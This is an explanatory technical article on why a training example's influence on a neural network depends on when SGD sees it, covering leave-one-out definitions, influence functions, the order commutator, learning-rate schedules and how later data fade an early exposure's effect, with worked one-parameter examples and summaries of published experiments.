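# Why a training example's influence depends on when it is seen

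## What it means to ask what one training example did

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to particular examples in its training data. A developer might want to know which documents led a language model to make a false statement, or which mislabelled images made a classifier less accurate. The underlying question is always how the finished model would differ if a particular example had been absent. For many classical statistical models, the answer depends only on which examples the dataset contains. For neural networks, it also depends on when the example appears in training, because a network learns through a long sequence of small corrections, and making the same corrections in a different order generally produces a different model.

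### How a training run works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written as θ. A loss measures how badly the network does on one example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example.

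Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes such steps over and over. It starts from random parameters, the initialisation. At step t it picks a small group of examples, the batch Bₜ, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters against the average:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ), summing over the examples zᵢ in Bₜ

Here |Bₜ| is the number of examples in the batch and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batches. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. An exposure is one use of one example in one update, so an example in a three-epoch run has three exposures. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that large language models are often trained for a single epoch because their datasets are so big. In single-pass training, each example has exactly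 one exposure.

An example's influence depends on when it is seen for two reasons. SGD computes each gradient at the current parameters, θₜ, so the same example produces a different update at step 10 than it would at step 10,000. Every later update then starts from the parameters which that update produced.

### What "influence" can mean

The influence of a training example on a test item is the test loss with the example removed minus the test loss with it kept. A positive number means that the example helped, though several papers subtract in the opposite order. This definition does not specify what "removing" covers, and some questions about timing involve no removal at all.

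The most familiar change is to remove the example from every update. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines this for a particular run. Training restarts from the same initial parameters and goes through the same batches in the same order, but leaves the example out of every batch that contained it. The average in each of those batches still divides by the original batch size, so the remaining examples keep their old weight. Hara and colleagues call the resulting difference in parameters SGD-influence. Computing it exactly means rerunning SGD once for each example, which they consider demanding even for a dataset of about a hundred examples, so they want to estimate it.

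A narrower change deletes one exposure to the example. In what Wang and colleagues call trajectory-specific leave-one-out, training omits the example from the batch at one chosen step, and all later updates use their original batches, though from slightly different parameters. They credit the definition to Hara and colleagues, which is accurate for single-pass training, where the example has only one exposure. Over several epochs the definitions differ, because Hara and colleagues' SGD-influence removes every exposure.

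One can also move an example, keeping it in the data but using it at a different step. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this for whole batches, starting from the same initial parameters and training on the same batches in a new order. If the first batch of a thousand moves to the end, the other 999 each come one step sooner, and under a varying learning rate each of them gets a slightly different step size. Swapping the example with another avoids this shift but changes the timing of both. Replacing an example with a new one at the same step is instead a deletion combined with an addition.

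The second choice is how to treat the rest of the run. Initialisation and batch order are random, so two runs on identical data give different models. One option is to hold both fixed, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call single-model attribution. This suits asking what an example did to a particular model. The other option is to average over many fresh runs, which suits asking what would typically happen if a new model were trained without the example. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any averaged prediction into a part that a better method could reduce and a part due to run-to-run variation, which no function of the dataset can predict. The second part is zero when the run is held fixed. Averaging perfect answers for every fixed run would give a perfect answer for the training procedure, but that average could still be wrong about every individual model.

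A plain average over random training orders hides the effect of timing. To measure that effect, Yang and colleagues fix one batch at a chosen position, shuffle all the others, and average the final performance over the shuffles. Repeating this for each position gives the average effect of seeing the batch early or late, independent of any particular set of neighbouring batches.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers an investigator who has downloaded a finished model but has neither the training procedure nor any intermediate copies. This person cannot go back and find out what an example contributed. They can only train the model further, once with the example and once without, and compare the results to measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example. Wei and colleagues treat the order of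 examples in this further training as a nuisance and average over it. The measurement does not take into account the step at which the original run used the example.

### Two updates, worked in full

These counterfactuals differ even for a model with one parameter θ, starting at 0 and trained with a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per batch. Example A has loss ½(θ−1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Example B has loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Their gradients are θ−1 and θ, so an update on A moves θ halfway to 1, and an update on B moves it halfway to 0.

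| Run | Path of θ | Final θ | Change from "A then B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0 → 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| B alone (A deleted) | 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B then A (A moved to the end) | 0 → 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

In the run "A then B", deleting A lowers the final parameter by 0.25, and moving A to the end raises it by 0.25. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Deletion measures the effect of A's presence by comparing an early A with no A, while the move measures the effect of its position by comparing an early A with a late one. With only two examples, moving A to the end is the same as swapping it with B; three examples would be enough to distinguish the two operations.

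The effect of moving an example can still be calculated from the effects of deleting it. Deleting A from "B then A" also leaves B alone and a final θ of 0, so a late A adds 0.5 to the final θ and an early A adds 0.25. The effect of the move is the difference, 0.25. The same subtraction works in a full-sized run as long as every other example keeps its batch and its learning rate, because deleting the moved example from either version then leaves the same run. A method that could score single deletions accurately at every position would therefore give the effects of moves as well.

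Converting a change in parameters into an influence requires a test item. If the test item has the same loss as A, the test loss is 0.281 after "A then B" and 0.5 with A deleted, so A helped, with an influence of about +0.219. Moving A to the end would have helped more, lowering the test loss to 0.125. If the test item has the same loss as B, the influence of A is −0.031, a small harm, and moving A to the end makes the harm worse. If the two orders are equally likely and the experimenter averages over them, deleting A lowers the final parameter by 0.375 on average, which does not match the change in either order.

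Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, ran a comparison of this kind on a small network and a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two training configurations differed only in the order of the first two images of one class. The first of those images received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later, and scores were similarly inconsistent across several random seeds. The scores estimate the effect of removing the image at each position; the experiment did not use retraining to measure how moving the image changed the model. The image scored higher when it came earlier, whereas A in the toy case counts for more when it comes last. Which direction holds depends on the learning rate and on the data that follow.

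If the run instead uses A twice and leaves B out, the parameter θ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. With either exposure deleted, the remaining one takes θ from 0 to 0.5, so each deletion lowers the final value by 0.25. Deleting both leaves θ at 0, a drop of 0.75, which is more than the two separate drops combined (0.5). When only one exposure is deleted, the other makes up for part of its effect, so the deletion shows only what the second use of A added to the first.

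With two exposures, the gap between the effect of deleting both and the sum of their separate effects is mostly due to the large learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, deleting both changes the model by 0.0199, and the separate changes sum to 0.0198. But small steps accumulate over many exposures. With a hundred exposures at the same rate, deleting all of them changes the model by 0.634, while the hundred separate changes sum to about 0.370. This matters in practice because the estimator that Hara and colleagues propose for training over several epochs adds up the effects of the separate exposures. On the two-exposure run above, it would give a change of −0.5 for deleting A, but the true change is −0.75. Such a sum is a reasonable approximation when an example's exposures together move the model only a little, and it gets worse as they move it further.

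### The classical influence function

Long before anyone asked about the timing of exposures, statisticians had a formula for the effect of deleting a data point, and it contains no training run. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this formula, the influence function, into modern machine learning. It starts from the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, and the minimum shifts slightly, by some amount Δ. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so at the new one

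0 ≈ HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z; θ̂), which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

where H is the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of second derivatives that records how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. A test item's loss then changes by the shift in parameters multiplied by the test item's own gradient:

influence of z ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(z_test; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

So a training example matters to a test item if their gradients are related. It matters more if its gradient lies in a direction where the Hessian is small, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters only weakly in that direction, and removing the example moves them further.

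Koh and Liang derive this by assuming that θ̂ is the minimum and that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which rules out a second minimum. Assuming this also means assuming that order is irrelevant. Every term in the formula is computed from the finished model, and none involves a step number, learning rate or neighbouring batch. Wang and colleagues point out that if the same document appears at step 10 and again at step 10,000, both copies get the same score because they have the same gradient at θ̂. Koh and Liang also give a formula for the effect of replacing one example with another, which is the difference between the two examples' scores. Swapping two examples in the training order amounts to two opposite replacements, so the predicted effect is exactly zero.

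In some settings, the difference between the influence scores of two copies of the same training example should be zero, even when the copies are seen at different times. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number everywhere, it has a single minimum, and every run that converges ends there regardless of its path. Deleting either copy leaves the same dataset and hence the same minimum.

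Even with a convex loss, the final model is independent of the order of the examples only if training converges. The average of A's and B's losses is strongly convex, with its minimum at θ = 0.5. But if training keeps alternating between A and B at a learning rate of 0.5, θ ends up cycling between 2/3 after each update on A and 1/3 after each update on B, so the final model still depends on which example came last. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two values are about 0.503 and 0.497. The effect of order disappears only as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, and it has to shrink slowly enough for the parameters to reach the minimum first.

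Neural networks also lack this convexity. Their loss has many minima, and the course of training determines which one a run approaches. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argues that the formula corresponds more naturally to deleting an example and continuing from the finished parameters than to retraining from scratch. For a strongly convex loss, both procedures reach the same minimum, but for a network they need not. Koh and Liang's own test on a small convolutional network found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. To obtain the actual changes, they deleted each example and trained for 30,000 further steps from the finished parameters. Because they never replayed the original run without the example, the test could not measure the example's effect at the step where it was originally seen.

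*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) considerably weakens the convexity requirement. It tracks, update by update, how the parameters respond when an example carries slightly less weight each time it is seen. It proves that if the learning rate decays suitably and the run settles at a local minimum, then under some further technical conditions this response approaches the influence function at that minimum. The influence function may not capture movement along directions in which the loss is flat, and this movement generally depends on the history of the run. In the paper's regression experiment, such movement made almost no difference to the predictions, and late in training the update-by-update calculation and the influence function agreed with a correlation of about 0.9.

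Long training can therefore remove much of the effect of timing even without convexity, although the order of the data may still determine which minimum the run finds. However, the proof assumes that SGD draws batches from the whole dataset indefinitely, so every example is seen repeatedly. Single-pass training of a language model uses each document once and stops when the data run out.

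## Why swapping two updates changes the model

In the one-parameter example, "A then B" ended at 0.25 and "B then A" at 0.5, although both runs used the same two examples. Swapping almost any two gradient steps in a neural network also changes the result. For small steps, we can calculate the size and direction of the difference from the slopes and curvatures of the two losses.

### The derivation

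Suppose a training run has reached parameters θ, and its next two updates use A and B in either order. A and B can be single examples, batches or whole datasets, because the calculation only requires each to have a loss. Both updates are plain SGD steps with the same learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at θ, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians at θ.

If A comes first, its update moves the parameters to θ − ηg_A. The update on B then uses B's gradient at this new point, which a Taylor expansion approximates from quantities at θ:

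g_B(θ − ηg_A) = g_B − ηH_B g_A + O(η²)

The vector H_B g_A says how B's gradient changes as the parameters move along A's gradient. A's update moves them by −ηg_A, so B's gradient changes by −ηH_B g_A. The symbol O(η²) stands for the remaining terms, which shrink at least as fast as η² when η gets smaller. Taking the step on B with this gradient gives

θ_AB = θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A + O(η³)

and exchanging the letters gives the other order:

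θ_BA = θ − ηg_B − ηg_A + η²H_A g_B + O(η³)

The terms in η are the same in both, so they cancel in the difference:

**θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)**

The vector H_B g_A − H_A g_B is the order commutator, also called the Lie bracket of the two updates. H_B g_A is the correction to B's update when B comes after A, and H_A g_B is the correction to A's update when A comes after B. The order matters to the extent that these corrections differ.

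In the example, g_A = −1, g_B = 0 and both Hessians are 1 at the starting point, so the formula gives 0.25 × (−1 − 0) = −0.25. This equals the actual difference between the two orders, 0.25 − 0.5. The formula is exact here because both losses are quadratic, so their curvature never changes. For other losses, *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) bounds the error by ½Mη³(‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²), where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and M limits how fast either Hessian changes near θ. The formula is therefore less reliable when gradients are large or curvature changes quickly.

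*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) checked the formula on small image classifiers by taking one step on each of two tasks, in both orders. At learning rates of 0.01 and below, the measured difference was within about 1% of the prediction. At 0.1, it was 12% smaller than predicted on one dataset and 5% smaller on another.

The formula also holds only if the two steps have equal learning rates and the optimizer has no memory. If the learning rate changes between the steps, swapping the updates changes which gradient gets the larger step, which adds a difference of order η times the relative change in the rate. Momentum and Adam carry information from one update to the next, and *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) notes that this makes the effect of reordering first order in η.

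### When the order makes no difference

Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. This happens when A's loss and B's loss depend on no parameters in common. Neither update then changes the other's gradient, so both terms of the commutator are zero.

The order of two updates can matter even when their gradients are perpendicular. Take a model with two parameters, both starting at 0, where A's loss is θ₁ and B's loss is θ₂ + cθ₁θ₂ for some constant c. At the start, A's gradient involves only θ₁ and B's involves only θ₂. But an update on A moves θ₁ to −η, which changes the slope of B's loss along θ₂ from 1 to 1 − cη. The final value of θ₂ is therefore −η + cη² if A comes first and −η if B does. Something similar happens throughout a multi-layer network, where the gradient for a weight in one layer generally depends on the weights in other layers.

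Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, argues that the commutator is probably close to zero for two batches from the same task, because their gradients tend to be aligned, and probably large when the data distribution changes. Aligned gradients alone don't guarantee a commutator near zero. In the one-parameter example, the gradients of A and B at θ = 2 are 1 and 2, so both updates move θ in the same direction, but the commutator is −1.

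Exchanging A and B flips the sign of the commutator. If A and B are independent draws from the same data, both orders are equally likely, so the commutator is zero on average, though it can still be large for a particular pair. If all of A's dataset comes before all of B's, the two orders are no longer equally likely, and the effects of many pairs can add up in the same direction.

### The part that both orders share

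The average of the two orders also contains a term in η²:

½(θ_AB + θ_BA) = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + ½η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) + O(η³)

By the product rule, H_B g_A + H_A g_B is the gradient of the inner product g_A·g_B, so the average of the two orders contains the term ½η²∇(g_A·g_B). This term pushes the parameters towards values where the gradients are better aligned. The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that a small step on either example lowers the loss on both. "A then B" equals the average plus ½η² times the commutator, and "B then A" equals the average minus the same amount.

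In the one-parameter example, a single step using the sum of both gradients at θ = 0 would give 0.5. The alignment term lowers this to 0.375. The commutator then shifts the result by 0.125, down for one order and up for the other, giving 0.25 and 0.5.

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses the alignment term to explain why the algorithm Reptile works. Reptile looks for initial parameters from which a network can learn a new task quickly. It repeatedly picks a task, takes several gradient steps on it, and moves the initial parameters part of the way towards the result. Training on all the tasks together looks almost the same but can produce a useless starting point. Reptile differs because its k steps on each task give k(k−1)/2 pairs of batches, and each pair contributes an alignment term. The expected update therefore favours parameters where a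 step on one batch also helps with other batches from the same task. Relative to the ordinary gradient term, this effect grows in proportion to both the learning rate and k, though Nichol and colleagues warn that their expansion holds only while the product of the two is small.

Whether sequential training "pushes towards alignment" depends on the baseline. The comparison above uses a single step on the sum of the two losses, whereas Dherin compares both procedures with gradient flow, the continuous path that training would follow with infinitely small steps. Up to higher-order terms, a single step on the summed loss behaves like gradient flow with an extra penalty of (η/4)‖g_A + g_B‖². Expanding the square gives a term (η/2)g_A·g_B, which favours gradients that oppose each other. Two successive steps have only the penalties (η/4)‖g_A‖² and (η/4)‖g_B‖², plus a commutator term. Sequential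 updates thus favour alignment relative to the combined step because they lack its penalty on alignment.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the average result of one epoch over every possible order of its batches. For a small learning rate η, that average stays close to gradient flow on the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. The commutators cancel in the average because every order that puts one batch before another has a matching order with the two exchanged, leaving only the part that all orders share. This result describes the mean of many runs. A single run uses only one order, so the effect of its commutators remains in the final model.

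### How small swaps add up

In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.01, A's update moves θ by 0.01 when θ starts at 0. Swapping A with a neighbouring update on B changes θ by 0.0001, or 1% of that. Moving an example past m later updates takes m such swaps, and to leading order their effects add. Once m is around 1/η, the total can be as large as the example's own update.

For example, suppose one run uses A once and then B a hundred times, while another uses B a hundred times and then A once. θ ends at about 0.0037 with A first and at 0.01 with A last, a difference of 0.0063. Adding up the hundred commutator terms predicts that θ will be 0.01 lower with A first. This estimate is too large because it treats every swap as if it happened at the starting parameters, but it has the right order of magnitude. A's timing now matters nearly as much as whether the run used A at all.

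In real training, the later updates use varied data, so their effects partly cancel. Averaged over m later batches, the commutator with A is H̄g_A − H_A ḡ, where H̄ and ḡ are the average Hessian and gradient of those batches. Random differences between the batches tend to average out, but this expression is usually not zero for a given A. It would average to zero only if A were also redrawn at random from the same data.

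When training uses batches, the effect of swapping two examples depends heavily on the other examples in their batches. Suppose two neighbouring batches have 64 examples each, and one example from the first trades places with one from the second. Expanding the two updates as before gives the commutator of the traded examples a weight of η²/64². But the trade also changes when each of them is used relative to the 126 examples that stay in place, and these interactions have the same weight per pair. Together they will usually be much larger than the direct interaction between the two traded examples.

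If a run takes k steps on dataset A and then k on dataset B, swapping the datasets reverses the order of k² pairs of updates. The leading effect is therefore k²η² times the commutator, the same as for a single swap with a learning rate of kη. With η = 0.01 and 20 steps on each example, the one-parameter model ends at 0.149 if the steps on A come first and at 0.182 if the steps on B come first. The difference is 0.033, compared with 0.04 from the formula, and is more than 300 times the effect of swapping one pair.

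### Predicting which dataset should come first

The commutator describes a change in parameters, but a developer choosing an order usually cares about the loss on some target data E. To leading order,

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g_E is the gradient of the target loss. If the right-hand side is negative, training on A first should give the lower loss. Sweeney computes g_E at θ − η(g_A + g_B), the point that both orders approximately reach, rather than at the starting parameters. The one-parameter example shows why this can help. If the target has the same loss as B, its gradient is zero at θ = 0, so the starting point gives no preference between the orders. At the shared point, θ = 0.5, the formula predicts that "A then B" will have a target loss lower by 0.125. The true difference is 0.094, in the same direction.

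The calculation uses Hessian-vector products such as H_B g_A, so it never needs the full Hessian, which would be far too large to store for a language model. In Sweeney's implementation, each product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. Predicting the order for one pair takes three gradients and two of these products, or about seven gradients' worth of computation. Trying both orders with k steps per dataset takes 4k gradients, so prediction requires less computation after only a few steps.

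In the main experiments, Sweeney took two kinds of text from a collection of 17, including legal documents, scientific papers and code, and predicted which training order would give the lower loss on a third, the target. Both orders used the same batches. With one step per dataset, the predictor chose the better order in 82% to 92% of cases across four language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. On Llama-3.2-1B, the commutator was right 93.6% of the time. A simpler rule, which trains last on the dataset whose gradient is more similar to the target's, was right 77.5% of the time on the same cases, so the curvature terms improve the prediction.

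Sweeney then kept the prediction from the starting parameters and trained for longer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the prediction of the better order was still correct. Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and responses, and preference tuning trains it on pairs of responses with one marked as better.

| Steps on each dataset | Domain text, Llama-3.2-1B | Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Preference tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
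|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 94.3% | | |
| 10 | 89.4% | | |
| 20 | 81.5% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 50 | 65.3% | | |

This decline is to be expected, because the formula uses only the starting slopes and curvatures, which become outdated as the parameters move. The rate of decline is less certain. In an earlier, smaller run on Llama-3.2-1B with one random seed, accuracy had already fallen to 81.9% at five steps and 71.6% at twenty. But the errors seem to fall mostly on pairs where the order makes little difference to the loss. At 50 steps per dataset, choosing the predicted order still removed 54.7% of the avoidable loss from choosing an order at random.

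The predicted growth with η² also holds only roughly. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.003, should make the difference caused by swapping two one-step updates a hundred times larger. In Sweeney's measurements, the average difference grew by factors of about 29, 63, 165 and 267 for the four language models. Measurement noise at the smallest rate and higher-order terms at the largest could both contribute to this spread.

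Most of these tests on language models involved training only two weight matrices in the final layer, about 1% to 2% of the parameters, so they leave out much of the interaction between layers. When Sweeney trained the corresponding matrices in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%, lower but still well above chance. The method also relies on plain SGD. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the same predictor was right 47% to 57% of the time.

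Any reordering is a series of swaps, so pairwise predictions can be combined to order more than two datasets. With three source datasets, adding up the scores for each pair identified the best of the six possible orders in 175 of 200 cases. For 85 programming languages with one step on each, the predicted order gave a lower loss on Python than about 99% of 500 random orders. These results support the leading-order theory for short schedules, and even 50 steps per dataset is very short compared with training a language model from scratch.

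### Longer runs and forgetting

Kwapong tested, over several hundred steps on much smaller models, whether the commutator could predict catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on an old task when a network learns a new one. Dherin had conjectured a link between the two but had not tested it.

Kwapong split each of three image datasets into five two-class tasks and trained networks on pairs of tasks in both orders. The old task's loss was higher when it came first, and the increase almost exactly matched how much the network forgot during the second task. This match is nearly guaranteed, because a network that learns the old task last finishes near its best performance on it. A more informative test compared the loss difference with the size of the commutator during the first 20 of roughly 400 steps on the new task. For networks that had learned the old task well, the rank correlation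 was between 0.68 and 0.83, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the runs identically. The commutator predicted the distance between the two final sets of parameters less reliably, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69, although the one-step formula describes that distance most directly.

The prediction failed on a small convolutional network that reached only 78% accuracy, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.29 in two versions of the experiment. Kwapong traces much of the failure to unfinished learning. Once a network has learned task A well, A's gradient g_A is close to zero, and the commutator is mostly −H_A g_B, which measures how an update on B changes A's gradient. In the convolutional network, A's gradient was still 94% as large as B's in one version and 38% in the other, compared with 2% to 7% in the networks that had learned the task well. Updates on B could change A's loss directly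 through this remaining gradient, and the size of the commutator does not measure that effect. Unfinished learning doesn't explain the whole failure, because most of the damage in the second version still came from curvature.

The order of two updates can also be detectable in the final parameters. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney took pairs of language models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with one SGD step on each dataset. Comparing the difference between their parameters with the commutator showed which model was trained in which order in 92% of cases. The test requires both models and knowledge of both datasets, and the signal it relies on fades as training continues.

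## How the learning rate and later data change the effect of one exposure

The order commutator describes the effect of swapping two neighbouring updates. To find the effect of deleting one exposure from a long run, we have to follow the resulting parameter change through every later update. Hara and colleagues worked this out for plain SGD.

### The formula for one exposure

Take a run with one example per batch and delete example z from step s. The original run moves the parameters by −ηₛ∇ℓ(z; θₛ) at that step, while the altered run leaves them where they are. Right after step s, the altered run's parameters minus the original's are therefore

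δₛ₊₁ = ηₛ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)

From then on, both runs use the same data. At a later step k, the two runs compute slightly different gradients because their parameters differ. If the gap δₖ is small, the gradients differ by about Hₖδₖ, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on step k's data at θₖ. After the update, the gap is

δₖ₊₁ ≈ δₖ − ηₖHₖδₖ = (I − ηₖHₖ)δₖ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later update multiplies the gap by a factor of this kind. Taking the inner product of the final gap with the test item's gradient gives the change in test loss:

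**influence of the exposure ≈ ηₛ · ∇ℓ_test(θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) · ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)**

With larger batches, ηₛ becomes ηₛ divided by the batch size, and Hₖ becomes the average Hessian of the batch. The step number s affects the result through the learning rate and the example's gradient at that step, and through the later updates. Momentum and Adam need a longer formula, because removing a gradient also changes the optimizer state.

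In the one-parameter run "A then B", deleting A changes θ by 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 before the update on B. B's loss has curvature 1, so that update multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.5 and leaves −0.25, which is exactly the true change in the final θ. If the test item has the same loss as A, the gradient of that loss at the end of the run is −0.75, and the estimated influence is (−0.75) × (−0.25) = 0.1875. The true value is 0.219. The error comes entirely from treating the test loss as linear over the change in θ.

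Multiplying out these matrices is impractical for a large network, so Hara and colleagues work backwards from the test item's gradient, u. At each step, from last to first, they take the inner product of u with the gradient of each example in that batch and scale it by the learning rate over the batch size, then replace u with u − ηₖHₖu. One backward pass through the training run scores every exposure for one test item. The pass needs only Hessian-vector products, but it requires the parameters from every step, which take a lot of storage. Wang and colleagues instead compute the final gap that each exposure leaves, which they call its data value embedding. Scoring a new test item then takes one inner product per exposure.

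### The learning-rate schedule

Estimating a mean isolates the effect of the learning rate schedule. Let each example be a number x with loss ½(θ−x)², where θ is the current estimate. An update with learning rate η replaces θ with (1−η)θ + ηx. This gives the new example a weight of η and multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1−η. The table shows the weight of each example in the final estimate after ten steps.

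| Step | Constant rate of 0.25 | Rate of 1/t | Linear fall from 0.5 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.1 | 0.131 |
| 6 | 0.079 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 7 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 8 | 0.141 | 0.1 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0.188 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

With a constant learning rate, the last example counts about 13 times as much as the first. A rate of 1/t turns the procedure into an ordinary running average, so the order of the examples has no effect on the final estimate. Under the linear schedule, the examples at steps 6 and 7 count most. The first example gets the largest step, but the large steps that follow overwrite most of its effect. No later steps overwrite the last example, but its own step is small.

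Two consecutive examples have equal weight if 1/η rises by exactly the curvature of the loss between their steps. A smaller rise gives the later example more weight, and a larger rise gives the earlier one more. Under the linear schedule, 1/η rises from 4 to 5 between steps 6 and 7, which matches this loss's curvature of 1, so the examples at those steps have equal weight.

A neural network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, so no schedule can give all training examples equal weight in every direction. If the loss in the worked example had half the curvature, the 1/t schedule would give the first training example a weight of 0.176 and the last a weight of 0.05. With double the curvature, the weights would be 0 and 0.2. The same schedule can therefore favour early data in some directions and late data in others, so data seen while the learning rate is high does not always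 matter most.

These weights measure how the final estimate responds to the value of x. Deleting an exposure instead skips the update at that step, which changes the final estimate by the weight times θₛ − x, the example's gradient. Suppose all ten examples equal 1, θ starts at 0 and the rate is 1/t. Deleting the first exposure lowers the final estimate from 1 to 0.9. Deleting any other exposure changes nothing, because the first update already brings the estimate to 1. The effect of deleting an exposure can therefore depend on its timing even when the examples are identical and reordering them could not change the model.

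Gradients in neural networks are also often large at first and shrink as the loss falls. Wang and colleagues cite this as one reason for the high scores they computed for the earliest batches of a language model's training run.

### What later data do to an earlier effect

Suppose two runs differ only in whether they included one exposure, and both then make twenty updates on the same data at a learning rate of 0.1. If the loss at each update has curvature 1 in the direction of the gap between their parameters, each update multiplies the gap by 0.9, and 12% of it remains after all twenty (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the later data are unrelated, with zero curvature in that direction, the gap stays the same size. If the curvature is −0.5, each update multiplies the gap by 1.05, and after twenty updates it is 2.65 times its original size. The gap grows because negative curvature makes the slope steeper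 further downhill, so the run that is further downhill moves faster.

A large step can also reverse an effect. If the learning rate times the curvature is between 1 and 2, the factor is between −1 and 0, so the gap changes sign and shrinks. If the product is above 2, the gap changes sign and grows.

With many parameters, later updates can also spread an example's effect to new directions in parameter space. In the earlier example of perpendicular gradients, where A's loss was θ₁ and B's was θ₂ + cθ₁θ₂, deleting A also changes the final θ₂, by −cη². A would then influence a test item that depends only on θ₂. A method that only compares the gradients of the training example and the test item would miss this influence.

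Wang and colleagues rewrite the product of factors in a way that shows which later examples are responsible for the fading. They approximate each Hessian by a sum over the batch of each example's gradient multiplied by its own transpose, ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ. Writing E⁽ˢ⁾(z) for the final gap left by example z at step s, their Theorem 2 gives

E⁽ˢ⁾(z) = ηₛ∇ℓ(z; θₛ) − ηₛ Σ (∇ℓ(z′; θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)) E⁽ᵗ⁾(z′)

where the sum covers every example z′ in every later step t. The first term is the gap that would remain if nothing followed. Each later example then subtracts a multiple of its own final effect, in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document about quantum computing. If many similar documents follow, they could teach the model the same things, and deleting the early one makes little difference. If it remains one of only a few on the subject,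 it keeps more of its influence.

A later example that contradicts an early one weakens its effect just as a similar one does. If the later gradient points the opposite way, the inner product is negative, but so is the later example's own effect along the shared direction, and the two signs cancel. The same happens with the mean estimate, where each update shrinks the weight of earlier examples regardless of the new value of x. After many contradictory documents, the model may no longer retain the early material, but after many similar ones it still does, and the early exposure is merely redundant. This is why Wang and colleagues distinguish the fading caused by similar documents from catastrophic forgetting.

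The theorem approximates the curvature by a sum of terms ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, which is never negative, so it cannot represent the growth by a factor of 2.65 in the example above. The approximation can also be inaccurate for individual examples. In logistic regression, where the model gives the correct label a probability p, the true curvature is proportional to p(1−p), while the approximation gives (1−p)². These agree at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the approximation is 99 times too small. The errors average out if the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For training data that a model has fitted very confidently, the theorem would understate how much later examples cancel the effect of an earlier one.

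### Several exposures, and the accuracy of the estimate

When an example is seen several times, we can reduce its weight slightly in every exposure. By the chain rule, the resulting derivative of the final parameters is exactly the sum of the derivatives for the separate exposures. This justifies the sum that Hara and colleagues use for training over several epochs.

The sum is inaccurate for complete removal because the derivative changes as the example's weight falls. In the earlier run that uses A twice, giving A a weight of w in both updates produces a final θ of w − ¼w². The derivative of this is 0.5 at full weight but rises towards 1 as w falls. The sum uses only the derivative at full weight, so it understates the effect of removing A completely.

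The theoretical guarantees for the formula are weak. For losses whose curvature always lies between two positive constants, Hara and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the predicted parameters. That bound is at least 1.4 times the largest effect that the same assumptions allow, so predicting zero effect would have a better guarantee. Without convexity, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

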